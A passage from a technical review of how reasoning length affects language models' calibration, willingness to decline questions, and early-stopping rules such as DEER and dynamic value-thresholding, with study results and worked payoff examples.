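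Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability captured most of what could be learned about a capable model's belief, so a designer with a strong model could ask for that probability instead of sampling ten answers. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that sampling works better with a small model.

The last test replays the planned stopping rule on the same chains and counts the wrong answers the rule accepts. If confidence and accuracy rise together when the chains are cut at fixed points, but confidence exceeds accuracy for the answers the rule accepts, the likely cause is that the rule checks each chain repeatedly.

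| Pattern | Likely explanation | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share and accuracy rise together | useful work | leave the chain alone |
| Share is high at 0% and stays flat | an early choice or an easy question | if accuracy is low, decide whether to decline before reasoning starts |
| Share rises but accuracy does not | harmful drift | recalibrate by length and stop earlier |
| Model declines at some cuts but answers at the end | a weak sense that information is missing | add an instruction to decline when the chain stops |
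| Only the replayed rule is overconfident | repeated looks | check less often or use a stricter threshold |

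## What experiments find about reasoning length, declining and calibration

Some experiments find that when models reason for longer, they become overconfident and answer questions they should decline. Others find that longer reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which questions the experimenters asked and what they measured.

In some experiments, researchers raised one model's reasoning budget or its effort setting, which many companies offer at levels such as low, medium and high. In others, they compared a model trained to write long chains of thought with an ordinary model built on the same base. Comparing two models can't show what a larger budget would do, because the training that lengthened the chains also changed the model in other ways.

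### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without access to a search engine, on three sets of factual questions. They told 12 of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied the length of the reasoning and counted right answers, wrong answers and declines.

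More reasoning seldom produced more right answers. One model, o4-mini, used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong answers changed much more. The table shows the change on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on many topics, as reasoning length increased.

| Model | Change in the share of questions answered wrongly |
| --- | --- |
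| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

Zhao and colleagues then compared each model's replies to the same question at two levels of reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors at the higher level were on questions it had declined at the lower level. For Grok-3 mini, by contrast, 93.1% of the errors that more effort removed became declined answers, and only 6.9% became correct answers. Longer reasoning mainly changed how willing the models were to answer, but whether it made them more or less willing depended on the model.

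If the share of wrong answers rises by 25 points, the share of right answers must rise by 25 points to offset this when λ = 1, and by 75 points when λ = 3. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b did not consistently improve.

With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to decline for those two models. The rise in GPT-5 mini's errors was therefore measured without an instruction that declining was acceptable.

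Zhao and colleagues also explain why accuracy barely improved. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, can't be deduced from other facts. The model computes its chain of thought from the question and its fixed weights, so the chain can't add information about the birthday that they lack. This limits accuracy, but a model may start below the limit, and extra reasoning can then help it recall something it learned in training or give it room to finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they had often run out of tokens at the smaller budget. The limit doesn't explain the new errors, since a model that gains no information could keep declining to answer.

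One possible cause is that the model becomes more confident in an answer as it reasons, even without new evidence. In one of gpt-oss-20b's chains, a date that begins as "maybe in 2005" becomes one the model is "fairly sure" of, with only invented details in between. Zhao and colleagues also report that the wrong answer first appears 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort but only 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This drop is partly an effect of length, so it doesn't by itself show that the model commits to an answer earlier. If the high-effort chain is eight times as long, the wrong answer appears after about three times as many tokens. It appears after more tokens whenever the high-effort chain is more than about 2.7 times as long.

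### Reasoning training and "I don't know"

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models with different training. Some are ordinary models. Others learned to imitate long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation), and others also went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Zeng and colleagues counted how often each model declined to answer on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

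| Family | Ordinary model | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | not tested | 81 |

Declining was usually the better choice for the ordinary models. On the questions they declined, the reasoning models that did answer were right only 2% to 4% of the time for Qwen and 11.4% for DeepSeek-R1. With λ = 1, such an answer loses on average more than 0.9 for the Qwen models and 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1.

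However, the prompt asked for the model's "best guess" and a confidence score. Declining went against that instruction, so the reasoning models may have followed it better. A guess does little harm if the model gives it 3% confidence, because software can filter it out. But the Qwen reasoning models' calibration error on these extra answers was between 0.65 and 0.72, so their average confidence must have been around 70%. A rule that accepts answers with confidence above 50% would let many of these guesses through.

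Reasoning training does not always have this effect. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined more factual questions than the non-reasoning GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

### Questions that have no answer

A question with missing information is different from a forgotten date, because a model can discover by reasoning that the information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give their dog, which needs 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer.

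Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models declined 24% less on average, and they also declined less in maths and science, where their training had made them more accurate. Both had learned from written chains of thought, but reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Tülu 3 models, which are publicly available from each stage of training, also declined less often after a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

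To test the effect of the budget alone, the researchers cut off the reasoning of the model s1.1 at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. As the limit rose, the model got more answerable questions right. On unanswerable ones, it declined no more often in one set of maths problems and less often in another. Cutting off the reasoning probably doesn't explain this fall, because a higher limit cuts off fewer chains. A distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its effort setting.

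The models tested are now old, and a small language model did the grading. The grader agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so it could miss small differences between budgets. A prompt that described when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more, without many needless declines, so part of the problem was that the models did not treat declining as an option.

Two experiments support that reading. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix software bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of cases at four increasing levels of reasoning effort. This increase is smaller than the margin of error, about 7 points, and changing the prompt had a larger effect. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks about things a video doesn't show, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined 4 to 13 points more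 often with reasoning switched on. A Qwen reasoning model expressed doubt in its reasoning for 24% of its made-up answers, the highest share of any model compared, but gave the answers anyway.

### Confidence stated after reasoning

Studies of stated confidence usually require a model to answer every question and check whether its stated confidence is accurate. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts this way, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and, for each answer, chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration.

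Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain why the reasoning models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a distilled reasoning model was right 72.7% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 71.8%, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence ranges. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its counterpart but still better calibrated.

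Yoon and colleagues also tracked confidence along the chain of reasoning. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they worked, while the ordinary models' did not. When the researchers removed the passages in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked, calibration got worse. These results are direct evidence against the idea that a longer chain always inflates confidence.

Their comparison of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning deserves less weight because the results printed for its reasoning mode are identical to those of another model, QwQ, in every column. One of the two sets may be a copying error. The comparison would otherwise be the cleanest test of what reasoning adds, since it uses the same model in both modes.

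Zeng and colleagues also found better calibration on questions where reasoning helps, but distillation and reinforcement learning seem to improve it in different ways. The table shows results for three 32-billion-parameter models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average confidence can be no higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error.

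| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% |
| Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% |

The distilled model may have been as confident as the ordinary one and looked better calibrated only because it solved more problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning was less accurate than the distilled one, and its confidence averaged at most 70%, so it had probably become more cautious. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.813.

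Across science questions, accuracy and confidence were lower when reasoning chains were longer. But hard questions take longer, so this doesn't show how extra reasoning affects confidence on any one question.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on the same questions at different levels of reasoning effort. They asked the models for a numerical confidence and averaged the results over the two. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers. Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but on average across all five benchmarks, both accuracy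 and calibration improved.

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a model can correct its confidence by reviewing its own work. A new session of the model receives the chain of thought and the answer, and gives a new confidence without changing the answer. In their example, a model gives 1961, with 75% confidence, as the year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the artist Richard Serra, but the correct year was 1969. The review identifies the date as a rough guess from biographical details and lowers the confidence to 20%.

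On average, a neutral request to review the work slightly increased calibration error, and a request to look for flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. The reviews helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated, more overconfident. The improvement is hard to interpret because a reviewer told to find flaws may also find them in right answers, and an overconfident model can become better calibrated by lowering every confidence score, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

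Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, measured how well models identify scientists' confidence in climate statements, although the title suggests a study of models' confidence in their own answers. They took statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, removed the scientists' confidence ratings, such as "medium" or "high", and asked models to restore them. If a model were 99% sure that the scientists wrote "low", the study would record a low confidence rating. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can detect its own errors.

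Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, restored 48.7% of the labels, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Lacombe and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that, beyond a modest budget, it became less accurate and rated the statements too highly. The test had only 300 statements, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. With a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 89.3% of the labels, but the published reports include each label in brackets after the statement, so the model may have found the answers by searching.

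### Problems that more computation can solve

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on 30 AIME problems. They used budget forcing to fix the reasoning length at values from 500 to 8,000 tokens. At each length, software accepted an answer only if the probability of its tokens was above a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and otherwise declined for the model. They scored the results with error penalties of 0, 1 and 20.

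As the budget grew, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved more problems and its average confidence in its right answers rose. With a penalty of 1, both models scored much better with a threshold of 0.95 than when they answered everything. The two improved at a similar rate when they had to answer every problem, but DeepSeek-R1-32B did substantially better at large budgets once the software could decline.

At the high threshold, more reasoning sometimes lowered selective accuracy, because the software accepted answers to more problems, including harder ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the error penalty, as in this invented example with 30 problems:

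| Budget | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Payoff per problem, λ = 1 | Payoff per problem, λ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10 | 0 | 100% | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Large | 18 | 2 | 90% | +0.53 | −0.73 |

The larger budget adds ten answers, eight of them right. That 80% accuracy is well above the 50% threshold for answering when λ = 1, but below the 95.2% threshold when λ = 20. Selective accuracy falls in both cases, so it can't show which budget is better.

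This is good evidence that longer reasoning can help a system decide when to decline, but the sample is only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Testing many budgets on the same problems doesn't make the sample larger. Jurayj and colleagues also left out the cost of computation.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used a larger set of questions, 198 from GPQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Both are multiple-choice, so they could stop a chain at any point and read the probability that the model gave each option. On MMLU-Pro, extra reasoning improved Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192.

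They also compared effort settings in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let a low-effort or medium-effort chain finish, then cut off a high-effort chain on the same question at the same length. The finished chain's answer was right 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often. When they stopped all the chains at 512 tokens, most of the lower setting's advantage came from questions where it had finished and the higher setting had not. On questions that neither had finished, neither had a clear lead, so the results don't show that the lower setting reasons better. High effort could be more accurate if allowed to finish.

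But finishing a chain made its probabilities worse. Between 21% and 36% of the answers from finished chains gave the correct option a probability below 0.01%, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the answers from high-effort chains cut short. Carlon and colleagues scored the probabilities with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.4, and a probability of 0.01% gives 9.2. By this measure, the unfinished chains did better in all eight comparisons, even though their most probable answers were less accurate.

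Such near-certainty in a wrong answer is a serious fault in a system that can decline, because the system may give the answer even with a threshold of 95% or 99%. A model that has already written "the answer is C" will give the token C a high probability whether or not C is right. This may explain why token probabilities worked better for Jurayj and colleagues, who often cut their chains short. The probabilities may therefore be more useful when read before the chain states a conclusion.

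More reasoning corrects some of these errors but leaves many in place. When Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B at points where its answer was wrong and then let it continue for a long stretch, it ended with the right answer 26.5% to 38.2% of the time and kept its original wrong answer 35.8% to 55.8% of the time, depending on the test.

A designer also can't control the length of the reasoning just by stating a limit in the prompt. Qwen3-14B reasoned 12% to 17% less when given a limit, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA, raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the typical length only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Under a tight deadline, an instruction to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, raising accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%.

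### The leading models in autumn 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, is more current. Its net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a decline, which corresponds to λ = 1 and d = 0. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not right. A model that never declines or gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, even if it makes few mistakes.

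Around the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply the shares of right and wrong answers in the table, which we can use to calculate each model's score under other penalties.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
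| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | about 5% | 59 | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it also guesses far more often on questions it can't answer. It is the better choice if errors carry no penalty but much worse at λ = 3, at least with its default behaviour.

The two models differ in much besides effort, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of reasoning length. The published comparisons of one model at different settings cover only the highest settings, where the differences are tiny, so they don't show what happens between low and high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next one up. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest.

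*HalluWorld* (2026) covers that wider range, with questions about a simulated world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's overall rate of false statements was 4.8% with no reasoning, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 7.2% with no reasoning and between 7.7% and 8.1% with it, but its rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% with no reasoning to 27.1% at maximum effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on work that takes many steps and found that at higher effort they often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort.

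Changing the model can matter far more than changing the setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Long reasoning therefore doesn't force a model to guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the test than GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Scores from September can't be compared directly with later ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

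### Why the findings disagree

| Study | Could more reasoning find the answer? | Could the system decline? | What the study measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | rarely | yes, and most prompts invited it | right answers, wrong answers and declines |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | no, but it could reveal the gap | yes, without an invitation | declines on unanswerable questions |
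| Zeng and colleagues | often in maths and science, rarely for facts | the prompt asked for a best guess | stated confidence and declines |
| Yoon and colleagues | often in maths and science, rarely for facts | no | stated confidence |
| Mei and colleagues | often on GPQA, rarely on SimpleQA | the prompt asked for an answer | stated confidence |
| Lacombe and colleagues | rarely | yes, but the task was to choose a label | agreement with experts' ratings |
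| Jurayj and colleagues | often | yes, through a threshold | token probability and payoff |
| Carlon and colleagues | often | no | accuracy and option probabilities |

How longer reasoning affects calibration depends a good deal on the kind of question. When the model can calculate the answer, a longer chain produces more correct answers, which justifies more confidence, but any rise in confidence is a mistake if the model can't calculate it. Mei and colleagues found both effects with the same two models.

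But Yoon and colleagues found good calibration on factual questions too, probably because their questions were easier. Yoon's and Zeng's teams both tested the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so its results can be compared across four sets of factual questions.

| Question set | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 72.7% | 0.042 | 77% |
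| NonambigQA | 49.1% | 0.195 | 69% |
| FreshQA | 36.3% | 0.483 | 85% |
| SimpleQA | 7.3% | 0.702 | 77% |

If the model was overconfident throughout, the last column is its actual average confidence. That average stays between 69% and 85% while accuracy falls from 73% to 7%. The model looks well calibrated on TriviaQA largely because its usual confidence happens to be close to its accuracy on questions of that difficulty. The two studies used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap in calibration. A designer who measures calibration on easy questions will therefore set a threshold that fails on hard ones.

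Overconfidence shows up differently depending on whether the system can decline. Zhao and colleagues let models decline, and some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Mei and colleagues required an answer every time and saw higher confidence in wrong answers. Both groups tested o3-mini on SimpleQA, and the same change in the model could have produced both results.

Better calibration also doesn't make a model more likely to decline. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower calibration error on SimpleQA than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 versus 0.515), yet it declined 81 times across the two factual sets, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. A designer can still benefit from such a model by having software decline when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, as Jurayj and colleagues did, instead of relying on the model to decline.

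Finally, a comparison can mislead if the set of answered questions changes. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for probability estimates at several levels of effort. Some models, including Gemini Pro, appeared to give better estimates at low effort. But at low effort Gemini Pro gave no valid reply to 21.5% of the questions, and those it answered tended to be easier. At high effort, all its replies were valid. Zeng and colleagues also measured calibration only on the factual questions a model had answered, so an ordinary model that declined its hardest questions was scored on an easier set. When they compared only the questions that both kinds of model had answered, the small distilled models were still worse calibrated than the ordinary ones, but DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3.

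None of these differences explains why gpt-oss-20b answered more questions with extra reasoning and Grok-3 mini declined more, since both had the same questions, prompt and option to decline. The most likely cause is how their developers trained them, which the experiment could not test. A designer can't predict from these studies whether extra reasoning will make a new model answer more or decline more, and has to measure it at each level of effort the system will use.

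## Rules that halt a single chain of thought

A model often has the right answer well before it stops reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, cut chains from a 14-billion-parameter model after 20% of their steps and made the model answer. It still solved 60.8% of the competition maths problems and 35.1% of the graduate-level science questions that it had solved with full reasoning. Most rules that halt a chain use this to save tokens and halt it only to answer, but a few newer rules can also halt it to decline.

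### Stopping early to answer

DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, reverses budget forcing, which can insert "Wait" to keep a model working. It looks for places where the model writes "Wait" of its own accord and uses them as chances to stop:

1. When the model writes "Wait", the software replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer.
2. The model writes a trial answer, and the software scores it from the probabilities of its tokens.
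3. If the score is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its answer.
4. If not, the software deletes the trial answer, and the model goes on from "Wait".

In the first tests, on four distilled models, DEER made chains 31% to 43% shorter on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The conference version (Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 models and reports smaller accuracy gains, of 0.3% to 5.0%.

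Newer models do not show these gains. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replayed ten stopping methods on recorded chains from five models. On maths and science, DEER was 2 to 12 points less accurate than full reasoning with all five. Some of the original gain may have come from chains that reached the length limit before giving an answer. In the first tests, the smallest model got 5.6% of the four-option science questions right with full reasoning. Guessing would score 25%, so many of its replies can't have contained a usable answer, which made full reasoning easier to beat for a rule that ends chains sooner.

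Other stopping signals have similar problems. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) has the model judge whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. In the replays, a variant of this method was less accurate than DEER on maths and science with four of the five models. Early exit does better on questions that need little reasoning. On Boppana and colleagues' recall questions, stopping when a probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance. But early exit can also lower scores substantially on factual questions. On two tests of factual reliability, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning, 52.4% with none and 46.5% with DEER.

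DEER has no step for questions on which no trial answer scores above the threshold. The model keeps reasoning until it stops by itself or reaches the length limit, as it would without the rule. It therefore uses the most tokens on the questions where its confidence is lowest, and then usually answers them. The general procedure that Nguyen and colleagues give for early-stopping methods has the same limitation, because every path through it ends in an answer.

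A high score is also a poor reason to answer when errors are heavily penalized. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied DEER's threshold of 0.95 at each step of full chains from five models on five benchmarks. The first trial answer to pass the threshold was wrong 44% of the time on average, and up to 69% of the time on hard contest problems. Waiting for three identical trial answers in a row gave a wrong answer 64% of the time. Some of these chains would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, so the figures don't measure the harm done by stopping. But with λ = 3 and d = 0, answers that are right 56% of the time lose 0.76 each on average.

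A designer can add an option to decline by checking the score of the last trial answer. This check prevents some wrong answers but saves no tokens on questions the model cannot answer, because by then it has used its whole budget.

### Declining partway through

*Knowing When to Quit*, by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, treats a chain of thought as a series of decisions. At each step the model either picks the next token, given the question and the text so far, or declines, which ends the chain and passes the question to a fallback such as a person or a stronger model. The reward is 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed value r between 0 and 1 for declining. All other steps have a reward of zero.

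To convert the earlier payoffs to this scale, we add λ to each and divide by 1 + λ. Declining is then worth

r = (d + λ)/(1 + λ)

which is also the answer threshold for a single decision. With λ = 3 and d = 0, r is 0.75.

The value of a partial chain is the average reward the model would get by carrying on to the end and answering. Since only a right answer earns anything, this equals the probability of eventual success:

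V = P(the final answer is right | the question and the text so far)

Dynamic value-thresholding declines at the first token where V is below r. If V never falls below r, the chain runs to its natural end and the model gives its answer. If V is known exactly, the rule does at least as well on average as always answering, because it replaces an expected reward below r with r.

In practice, a probe has to estimate V. Davidov and colleagues have the model write complete answers to questions with known solutions, then label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They give every token in the chain the same label as the final answer, so nobody has to judge whether the intermediate steps are correct. They then train a small two-layer network to predict the label from the model's hidden state at each token. For a prediction p, the training penalty is −log p when the final answer is right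 and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. If the model passes through similar states in 100 chains and 30 of them end in a right answer, the average penalty is lowest when the probe predicts 0.3. The probe therefore learns the probability of eventual success, even though each label records only one result.

Setting a threshold from the payoffs requires calibrated estimates. The probes were somewhat miscalibrated, so Davidov and colleagues used isotonic regression to work out what reward each threshold corresponded to. To decline a fixed share of questions instead, such as 30%, the operator finds the lowest estimate in each of a set of held-out chains and picks the threshold that 30% of these minimums fall below. The operator uses the minimum because the rule checks every token. On new questions from the same dataset, the share declined was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

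### Results on two small models

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared it with three methods that decide only once whether to decline, either before the model starts or at a fixed token: a probe, a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer correctly, and a version of the model fine-tuned to decline. The table shows selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when each method declines 90% of the questions.

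| Model | Answering everything | Best method that decides before the start | Best method that decides at token 100 | Dynamic value-thresholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Whether these gains are enough depends on the error penalty. With λ = 3 and d = 0, the Qwen model averages 0.064 per question under the dynamic rule, counting declined questions as 0. The Phi-3 model averages −0.044 per question even at 64% selective accuracy, so it would score higher by declining every question.

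On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Phi-3 and Qwen were right 87% to 88% of the time when they declined no questions. When they declined 70% of the questions, the dynamic rule raised accuracy on the rest to 97.5% for Phi-3 and 99.0% for Qwen. The best methods that decided at token 20 reached 87.1% and 88.5%, hardly better than declining at random.

The comparison favours the dynamic rule in one respect, because a chain that reaches an answer under this rule has passed a check at every token, including those near the end, where the probe has access to almost the whole solution. The other methods check only once, early in the chain. Davidov and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of letting the model finish and then declining if the probe's last estimate is low. Their results therefore show that reading more of the chain helps, but not how much stopping early reduces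 accuracy.

When the rule declined 60% to 80% of the GSM8K questions, it stopped after an average of 16 to 34 tokens, or about a sentence. It achieved 63% to 86% of the token savings of a probe that decides before reasoning starts when declining 10% of questions, and 92% to 95% when declining 90%.

The probe also transferred between the two datasets. When trained on GSM8K, it worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench, and the reverse transfer was only slightly worse. This is a modest test because both datasets are maths. Other probes have transferred badly. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the thought-calibration probe on maths problems and ran it on their maths and science benchmarks, it reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 80.2% to 30.8%, below the 46.9% that the model scored without reasoning.

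The age of the two models is a larger concern. They have about 4 and 7 billion parameters, and neither is a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, abandons one approach and tries another. This rule stops a chain as soon as its prospects look poor, so with a reasoning model it could stop a chain that would have recovered.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of ending with the right answer, and declining is worth 0.5. The next stretch of reasoning will raise that chance to 0.8 or lower it to 0, with equal probability. Value-thresholding declines now, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the model instead works through the stretch, it can carry on when the chance rises to 0.8 and decline when it falls to 0. That is worth

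0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Declining now is therefore right only if the stretch costs more than 0.15. (With λ = 1 and d = 0, all differences on the original scale are twice as large, so the limit is 0.30.)

The rule makes this mistake because V leaves out the option to decline later, which the full recursion includes. Davidov and colleagues also derive the recursion's condition for declining and offer a proof that their rule meets it. But the proof sets the value after the next token to zero, as if the model had already declined. The example is a counterexample to their claim if the stretch is a single token.

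Value-thresholding can lose everything the best rule would earn. In the four-check example, r is 0.75 and a model that must answer at the end is right 69.8% of the time. Value-thresholding would decline every question before the first check and earn nothing, while the best rule earns 0.080 per question after deductions for its checks.

The objective also doesn't penalize token use. It is the share of questions declined times r, plus the share answered times selective accuracy. A higher r does save tokens, because more chains fall below it, but the objective doesn't count those savings. If token use really didn't matter, the model would never have a reason to decline early, because it could always finish its reasoning and use the final estimate to decide whether to decline.

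Davidov and colleagues do include the value of waiting in one result, which compares their rule with one that decides only at a fixed token k. They prove that the dynamic rule's average reward is at least that of the fixed rule minus a "recovery surplus":

E[ max(V − r, 0), counted only if the dynamic rule has already declined ]

where V is the value when the fixed rule decides. In the example, a fixed rule that decides after the stretch earns 0.65. Half the chains that the dynamic rule gave up on would have recovered to 0.8, which is 0.3 above r, so the surplus is 0.15. The guarantee for the dynamic rule is then 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50, which is exactly what it earns. The surplus is zero if chains that fall below r never recover. It is also zero when the fixed rule decides before the first token, so with exact values the dynamic rule always does at least as well as deciding from the question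 alone.

They also prove that value-thresholding is the best of all rules that can decline, but only for an optimal model, meaning one that always picks the continuation with the highest reward it can still reach. An optimal model's value never changes along a chain, so waiting gives no new information. The model in the example isn't optimal, because it takes the hopeless path half the time when a better one is available. Optimality is an extremely strong condition. Some string of tokens states the right answer to any question that has one, so an optimal model would get every such question right and would hardly ever need to decline. The theorem therefore offers little support for using the rule on real models.

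A designer can keep the probe and correct the rule. The software records the probe's estimates along complete held-out chains, then tests several decline thresholds below r on those records, subtracting a penalty for every token used. The designer keeps the threshold with the highest average payoff and applies r only at the end of the chain. In the example, any threshold between 0 and 0.4 would keep the model working through the stretch and still make it decline if the chance fell to 0.

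### Counting expressions of uncertainty

A probe needs hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide. Xie, Wang and colleagues, in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use only the text of the chain. Their narrower aim is to halt the model when a question is ill-posed, for example because it lacks necessary information, without interrupting it on well-posed questions.

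Xie and colleagues looked for useful phrases by taking maths problems and deleting everything except the final question. One became "How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market?", with no mention of what she sells or at what price. Four models reasoned about both versions of 200 problems, which gave 800 pairs of chains. The researchers then trained classifiers to use sequences of two to four words to distinguish chains about the full problems from chains about the shortened ones. From the most informative sequences, they kept 102 that indicated that the answer is impossible to determine, that the user may have meant something else, or that information is missing. Examples are "cannot determine", "perhaps intended" and "missing information".

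They left out words such as "maybe" and "wait", which are also common when a model works on an ordinary problem. Adding transition words like "wait" gave no consistent benefit and caused more false halts on some benchmarks. DEER does almost the opposite, using "Wait" as a cue to consider answering.

Two rules check the phrase count every 250 tokens. A designer calibrates them on the target model's chains for well-posed questions and sets a limit on false halts, such as 5%. Calibration doesn't require examples of ill-posed questions, which helps because no set of examples could cover every way users leave out information.

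### The renewal-process test

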